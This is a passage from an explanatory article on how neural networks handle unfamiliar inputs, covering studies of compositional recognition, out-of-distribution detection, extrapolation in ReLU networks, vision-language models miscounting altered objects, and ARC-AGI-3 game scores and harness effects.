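| Red apple | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Red pear | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Green apple | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (1, 5) |
| Green pear (unseen) | (0, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |

Adding the features of the green apple and the red pear, then subtracting those of the red apple, gives the features of the green pear. When features combine this way, the theorem implies that seeing each colour and each object in just two combinations is enough to recognise all the other combinations. With ten colours and ten objects, that could mean seeing 20 combinations out of 100.

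The theorem does not establish that a given network will have this structure. If the network has learned "green apple" as a single pattern, it has no separate green part to combine with the pear. A new combination also differs from a new category. Someone who has seen apples and the colour green has seen all the parts of a green apple, but someone who knows apples and pears may not know what distinguishes a nectarine.

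### Larger models and categories that are not on the list

Recognising that an image belongs to none of the listed categories is a separate problem, and scale helps with it slowly. Li and colleagues tested 12 models, which differed in size and pretraining, on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD. They repeated the test for each model with a linear classifier trained on both familiar and new images.

Even with the largest model, the ViT-G/14 version of DINOv2, this classifier had an AUROC below 0.95. The researchers attribute the remaining error of over 5% to features that do not distinguish new images from familiar ones. As models grew, they acquired useful new features "at an extremely slow rate".

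An AUROC near 0.95 would still be a large improvement on the results for ordinary ImageNet networks, but real detectors did not reach it. For every model, the best of six standard scores did worse than the linear classifier, and the gap remained large for the biggest models. Using the new images to choose the most useful directions closed much of the gap, as it had for the smaller networks.

Li and colleagues concede that extensive pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, and recommend it to anyone who has to build a detector from a classifier.

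As with the models pretrained on the full ImageNet database, part of the benefit may come from earlier training on the supposedly new objects. DINOv2's training images came from across the internet and probably included many of the objects in ImageNet-OOD.

### Dogs with five legs

An object can also be new because one detail of a familiar object has been changed. Vo, Dang and colleagues (*Vision Language Models are Biased*, 2025) tested this with vision-language models, which accept pictures and reply in words instead of choosing from a list. They made 1,392 images on seven subjects, including animals with an extra leg, logos with an extra stripe and chessboards with a missing piece. People checked the generated images and rejected those that were poor or debatable. The researchers then asked the models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

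Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 all correctly answered every question about the unaltered subjects. The table shows their average accuracy on the altered ones.

| Altered images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Birds with three legs | 1.0% |
| Mammals with five legs | 2.5% |
| Car logos | 0.4% |
| Logos on shoes | 17.6% |
| All seven subjects | 17.1% |

About 76% of the answers would have been right for the usual version of the subject, such as four legs for a dog. This suggests that the models often answered from what they had learned about the subject instead of from the picture.

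It is not conclusive, because a model that misses one leg of a five-legged dog also answers "four". The perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't rule this out either, since a model can know that chickens have two legs without counting them. Two further experiments provide better evidence:

- When the researchers removed the background from the altered images, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. The background may have prompted the usual answer, although removing it could also make the details easier to see.
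- When they added the subject's name to the altered images, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. The name tells a model nothing about the number of stripes on a shoe, so this is a clearer sign that expectations affect the answer. But the effect is small.

The models also make errors that don't come from knowledge of famous objects. In another test, they saw a grid in which the number of circles or lines followed a pattern in every cell but one. They often gave the number that the pattern predicted for that cell, although the researchers had invented the grids and the models could not have memorised them.

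The form of the question also matters. In earlier tests with unusual pictures and yes-or-no questions, the best models scored between 31% and 89%, while guessing would give about 50% on a balanced set. The best of the five models here scored 20%. On some questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models reasoned for longer, then fell. Longer reasoning may have caused the decline, or the models may have reasoned for longer because the pictures were harder.

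All five models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores don't measure the much stronger models available in 2026. *CounterCount* (2026) examines the same kind of bias in how models count attributes, which suggests researchers still consider the question open.

### Telling coverage from generalisation when the data are secret

The experiments that removed drawings were possible because LAION is public. OpenAI has not released the images behind its original CLIP, and outsiders cannot retrain a model on data they don't have. A high score on an unusual test then has two possible explanations, wide coverage and real generalisation. Several tests could help to separate them:

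| Test | Expected if coverage explains the score | Expected if the model generalises |
|---|---|---|
| Compare equally difficult categories that are common and rare on the public web | Accuracy falls steadily as categories get rarer | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Change one detail of a familiar object | The model describes the usual version | The model is about as accurate as on the original |
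| Show an object designed after the training data were collected, with several written descriptions | The model does little better than guessing | The model picks the right description |
| Ask the developer to remove a style or category and train again | Accuracy on it falls sharply | Accuracy on it falls only a little |

The first test can work without access to the training data, because the same concepts tend to be rare in different web collections. Udandarao and colleagues used this to build "Let It Wag!", a test set of rare concepts. Models trained on private collections, as well as those trained on public ones, were significantly less accurate on it. This suggests that coverage also matters for models trained on private data, though one would still have to check that the rare concepts aren't simply harder to recognise.

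The last test gives the most direct evidence, but retraining a large model is expensive. It would be cheaper for developers to let outside researchers search the training data and count the images that match a test category. A count of zero would make a correct answer much more impressive, though a positive count would not prove that the model had learned from those images.

Tests with altered objects also lose their value once developers can train on them. Vo and colleagues have published their images, so a newer model that correctly counts five legs on a dog may have been trained on that image. Images altered after the developer finished collecting data would be better evidence.

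## Extrapolation tests, from simple functions to tasks designed to be new

Outsiders cannot check which images OpenAI used to train CLIP, but anyone can train a small network on the curve $y = x^2$ for $x$ from 0 to 3 and test it at $x = 10$, which is clearly beyond the training data. For photographs, language and games, "beyond the training data" can mean several things, and researchers disagree about which of them matters.

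### Inside and outside the training points

A common definition uses the convex hull of the training points. For points on a line, the hull is the range from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In general, it contains every weighted average of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$\text{Hull} = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_i w_i x_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1\Big\}$$

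By this definition, a network interpolates if a new input lies inside the hull and extrapolates if it lies outside. Suppose the training set consists of three two-pixel images, with values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their hull is a triangle. An image with values (0.3, 0.3) lies inside it, but one with values (0.6, 0.6) lies outside, even though each of its pixels is within the training range.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, nearly every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training points. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if there are more than $2^{d/2}/d$ training points, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. As a rough guide, this threshold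 is about 50 training points for 20 dimensions, 670,000 for 50 and 11 trillion for 100. A small CIFAR photograph has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel.

A point lies outside the convex hull of the training points if it is more extreme than all of them in even one direction. Suppose there are 999 training images and one new image, each with 3,000 pixels that vary independently. For each pixel, the new image has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the highest value and the same chance of having the lowest. On average, it will have the highest or lowest value for six pixels, and one is enough to put it outside the hull. Pixels in real photographs don't vary independently, but the hull also depends on every weighted combination of pixels, so there are many more directions in which the new image could be the most extreme.

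*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had similarly argued that high-dimensional data lie mostly near the boundary, so even new data from the training distribution require extrapolation.

Balestriero and colleagues confirmed the effect on real images. They also tested random sets of 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the share of test images inside the hull of the training images.

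| Number of features | Handwritten digits | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

The convex hull of the training data is a poor measure of novelty. An ordinary test photograph of a cat and a chest X-ray both lie outside the hull of the training photographs, but a network usually labels the cat correctly. The hull also contains images that are nothing like the training data, such as a half-and-half blend of a cat and a truck. And a network can mistake a dog for a cat because the two have almost the same features, even if the image of the dog is close to the training data.

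In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes the claim that networks always extrapolate. He trained a second network to compress the 128 features of small image classifiers into fewer numbers and reconstruct the features from those numbers. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the classifiers' accuracy, and in that compressed space, most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

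Both results can be correct because the hull depends on how one describes the data. Suppose two training points lie on a circle, at angles of 0° and 90°. A new point at 45° is inside their hull if one describes points by angle, but outside it if one uses horizontal and vertical positions, because the straight line between the training points cuts inside the circle. Balestriero and colleagues object that compression can hide extrapolation. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and showed that common methods for drawing such data in two dimensions do not preserve this property.

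An input's distance from the training data is more useful to know than whether it lies inside the hull. In Bonnasse-Gahot's tests on digits and CIFAR-10, closeness to training images was the better predictor of correct answers. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that image classification requires extrapolation, even with only 64 features, but calls its extent "significant yet limited". Ordinary test images may therefore lie just outside the hull, where a network can behave quite differently from how it behaves much farther away.

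### A curve continued as a straight line

Many networks are built from a simple function called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This tiny network has three of them:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + 2\max(0, x-1) + 2\max(0, x-2)$$

It gives exactly $x^2$ when $x$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and between those values it is off by at most 0.25. But above 2, all three parts are active and the output rises by 5 for every unit of $x$.

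| $x$ | Network | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 44 | 100 |
| 100 | 494 | 10,000 |

A ReLU network's output is made up of a finite number of straight or flat pieces, so its predictions must eventually follow a straight line as inputs move away from the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this happens almost as soon as inputs leave the training range. They trained networks of different depths and widths on various curves and fitted straight lines to the predictions just outside that range. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in every case.

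They also proved a version of this for very wide networks with two layers. If one moves away from the origin in a fixed direction $v$, the change in the output over a further step $h$ approaches a constant slope times $h$:

$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \to \beta_v\,h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

where $t$ is the distance already travelled and $\beta_v$ is the slope. The error in the slope shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

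Such networks therefore fail on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions outside the training range. They can learn a linear function, but only if the training data cover every direction. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training or restricted some inputs to positive values, the networks extrapolated badly even on linear functions. Xu and colleagues compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, much like the earlier example of cows on grass.

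A possible remedy is to build the nonlinear part of the task into the network. Finding the shortest route on a road map requires adding distances, which is linear, and choosing the smallest total, which is not. A network with a built-in operation for choosing the smallest number only has to learn the addition. In tests on shortest routes and two other problems, Xu and colleagues found that networks with suitable built-in operations worked on larger maps than those in training. But the designer has to know the form of the answer beforehand, and there is no obvious operation to build in for telling dogs from cats.

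### Why confidence can rise far from the data

When a classifier's logits are linear in its input, large inputs can push its probabilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose a network has one input, $x$, and its logits for two categories are $2x$ and $-x$. They differ by $3x$, so the probability of the first category is $1/(1+e^{-3x})$.

| $x$ | Logits | Probability of the first category |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2, −0.1 | 0.57 |
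| 1 | 2, −1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 4, −2 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 20, −10 | more than 0.9999999 |

If all the training inputs were between −1 and 1, the network would be most confident about the inputs it knew least about.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in nearly all ReLU classifiers. The argument has three steps:

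1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and its logits are linear within each one.
2. If one multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. In that region, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to the multiplier, so the top probability approaches 1.

The proof assumes that no two categories have identical weights in that region, which is almost always true of a trained network. It also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, which they can't in a digital photograph, because each pixel has a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured how much they had to multiply images of random noise before the network was 99.9% confident. The typical multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they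 brought the pixels back into the valid range, ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

To reduce this confidence, they trained networks to give every class equal probability when shown noise. They also searched for small changes to each noise image that would raise the network's confidence, and trained on the altered images. The table shows the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

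| Test images | Average top probability, ordinary training | With noise training | AUROC, ordinary training | With noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories | 0.95 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.999 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.856 | 0.852 |

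The method worked very well on noise and house numbers but made no difference on CIFAR-100, which consists of images of everyday objects and animals from other categories. A network can learn to assign low confidence to inputs far from its training data without getting better at detecting new categories close to that data.

### When predictions drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found almost the opposite pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a constant, usually close to the best answer a network could give without looking at the input:

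$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $y_i$ are the training labels. For an ordinary classifier, this constant is the share of each category in the training data. If half of a shop scale's training images were apples, 30% were pears and 20% were lemons, it would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

They tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. The test sets included noisy and blurred images, drawings, and photographs from other countries. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the network's predictions generally were to the constant.

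Their explanation is that a trained network's weights respond mainly to patterns in its training data. An unusual image contains fewer of those patterns, so its features shrink from one layer to the next. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. In networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues found that the biases alone produced almost exactly the best constant answer.

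The shop scale can illustrate this if its biases match the shares of fruit in its training data:

| Strength of the features | Apple | Pear | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical apple | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One tenth as strong | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Zero | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

This fits Dietterich and Guyer's finding that objects from new categories often have fewer active features. It also explains why some of the networks in the study, which predicted a number along with a margin of error, gave larger margins on unusual inputs. Smaller logits alone would not explain the larger margins, but they would be expected if predictions were returning to a cautious default.

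The drift has clear exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier had stronger features than ordinary ones, and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred but not when they contained speckled noise. It guessed higher ages for the speckled faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. In a test on Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the change larger. That may exaggerate the trend, since networks are usually less confident about inputs they get wrong.

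Engineers can use the drift by choosing the constant. Suppose a system earns 1 point for a correct label, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, always choosing the same label scores an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, which is worse than always declining. A network that predicts the points for each option will therefore drift towards declining. In Kang and colleagues' tests, such a network declined more often as images became more unusual, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. The method depends on the features getting weaker, so it would not help with a dog that has all the features of a cat.

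### Whether the three results conflict

The three results concern different ways of leaving the training data:

| Study | How the input changes | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Its values grow without limit | The output continues as a straight line |
| Hein and colleagues | Its values grow without limit | The top probability approaches 1 |
| Kang and colleagues | Its content or style changes, but pixel values stay in their normal range | Predictions often drift towards a constant |

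Confidence rises when logits continue as straight lines, because they move further apart. Outputs drift towards a constant when the features shrink. Multiplying the features of a typical apple by ten raises the probability of "apple" almost to 1, while dividing them by ten lowers it to 0.58. The noise experiments show both effects in one network. The CIFAR-10 classifier was less confident about noise than about familiar photographs, but became almost certain once the researchers multiplied the noise by about eight.

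The two results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule about all unfamiliar inputs. An average confidence of 0.83 on noise is lower than 0.95 but far above the 0.10 that equal probabilities would give.

Network design also affects extrapolation. Many modern networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard average and spread, so multiplying an input by ten has little effect on what later layers receive. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that in infinitely wide networks, a single such layer keeps the average output within fixed limits, however far the input is from the training data. In experiments with small networks and simple curves, the outputs of ordinary networks continued in a straight line, while those of networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

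Levelling off prevents extreme outputs but doesn't make the outputs correct. A network with a limited output can't follow $y = 2x$ indefinitely, although an ordinary ReLU network might. Limiting the outputs also doesn't guarantee low confidence. If the logits of two categories stay between −5 and 5, the top probability can still reach 0.99995.

### Familiar rules in new combinations

People can follow an instruction such as "jump twice" as soon as they know what "jump" and "twice" mean, even if they have never seen the words together. A green pear is likewise a new combination of familiar parts for a model that has seen green apples and red pears but no green pears.

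Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested extrapolation in 2018 with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands and the sequences of actions that carry them out. For "walk twice", the correct output is two walking actions. When they trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, accuracy on the rest was above 99%. They then trained networks on commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in many combinations. On new commands such as "jump twice", accuracy was about 1% at best.

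In 2023, they showed that a different training procedure could largely solve this problem. The network practised on many small tasks in which the same words had different meanings, instead of learning one fixed set of commands. Each task included a few examples followed by new combinations to interpret, so memorising what a word meant in an earlier task didn't help. The network then handled the "jump" commands almost perfectly, but it still failed when the correct output was longer than those in training.

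The failure in 2018 was therefore not inherent to neural networks. However, the new procedure trained the network specifically to combine words in new ways, so the kind of problem was familiar even though the individual commands were new.

Language models have a further advantage over the early SCAN networks, because they can write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether this helps with new combinations. They trained models from scratch on short strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. There were two basic operations:

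- Shift moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR.
- Rotate moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the training examples showed the intermediate string as well as the answer. The table shows how often the models got every step and the answer right.

| Test problems | Entirely correct |
|---|---|
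| Combinations that occurred in training | 100% |
| A new combination of operations that both occurred in training | 0.01% |
| One familiar operation and one new one | 0% |
| Only new operations | 0% |

A model that had learned every combination except rotating twice got the intermediate steps right on that problem, but its answers were almost always wrong. Another model had learned only to shift and then rotate. When asked to rotate and then shift, it always wrote the wrong intermediate string but the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result. A model's written explanation is therefore not reliable evidence of how it reached its answer.

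Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to reach four. But models generally learned a new combination quickly from very few examples, about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues take this as further evidence that models depend on similar patterns in their training data. It might also mean that the models had already learned most of what they needed and required only a few examples to combine it.

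They support their view with a limit on the error a model can make on new problems:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss, $\delta$ is the chance that the limit fails, and $\Delta$ measures how different the test problems are from the training problems, from 0 to 1. The formula limits the error when the test and training problems are similar, but doesn't show that the error must be large when they differ, so the evidence for failure comes entirely from the experiments. For combinations that never occurred in training, $\Delta$ is 1, so the limit is at least twice the largest possible loss, which is too high to rule out any level of error.

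Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights and found similar patterns at every size. They saw the same trends when they fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights. These results weaken the objection that the models were too small, although the best commercial models are probably much larger and trained on far more varied reasoning tasks.

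The lack of variety may matter more than the size. Two operations make only four possible pairs, so training on three of them does little to favour learning the operations separately over memorising three procedures. Shifting twice is also a special case, because two shifts of 13 return every letter to where it started. Lake and Baroni's 2023 result suggests a stronger test, in which models train on hundreds of operations in many combinations and are tested on combinations left out of training.

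### Games designed to be new

Nobody outside the developers knows what data the strongest models were trained on, so some researchers write new tasks to test them. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of 135 small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and win. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the test as a challenge to adapt "on the fly" to new environments. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge of the games solved all of them.

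The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation compares the model's number of actions with that of the second-best of ten first-time human players:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

If the person needed 10 actions, a model that needed 20 scores 25%, and one that needed 100 scores 1%. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 30% of the games.

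Scores rose very quickly after the test's release in March 2026:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at release after the foundation rescored it in April | Anthropic | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Anthropic | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI | 62.7% |

The figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the figure for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 62.7% score, which cost $26,000 to produce. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* still gave that score on 28 October 2026, along with a second score of 99.9%.

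The two Astra scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The lower score comes from the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory.

Memory can greatly affect a model's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between actions and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with these settings. A model can therefore score low because it forgot what it had discovered,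 even if it could cope with a new game.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects harnesses that were built for the test or contain knowledge of its format. An earlier experiment supports this distinction: with a hand-designed harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the skill in the first game evidently came from the harness and didn't transfer to the second.

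### A new game or a new kind of game

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months refutes any claim that such models can't learn games of this type. It is less clear what the rise shows about their ability to handle new kinds of task. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning and reports that the model translated some games into algebra, which its researchers had not seen a model do before. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public. *The Decoder* points out that the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles, rewarding it for exploring and discovering rules, without using the test's own games. Anthropic has not explained the improvement.

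Results on another test suggest that the improvement was partly specific to this type of game. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as two other leading models, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The Decoder reports Ning's view that this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though his test can't determine what data Anthropic used.

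Training on similar puzzles would change what the scores measure. A model that has practised on thousands of puzzle games is dealing with a new example of a familiar kind, much as an ordinary classifier does with a new photograph of a cat. The scores would still be meaningful, since Lake and Baroni's network also learned to handle new combinations by practising on related tasks, and the human players had presumably played other games before.

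Testers could measure how far a model's ability extends by writing several sets of games after the developer has finished training, each less like the public examples than the last. If the model had learned only the genre, its score should fall steeply from one set to the next, while human players' results should change much less. The sets would have to be equally hard for people, or a fall in the model's score might only reflect greater difficulty. As with the pictures of five-legged dogs, each set would be most informative the first time it is used.
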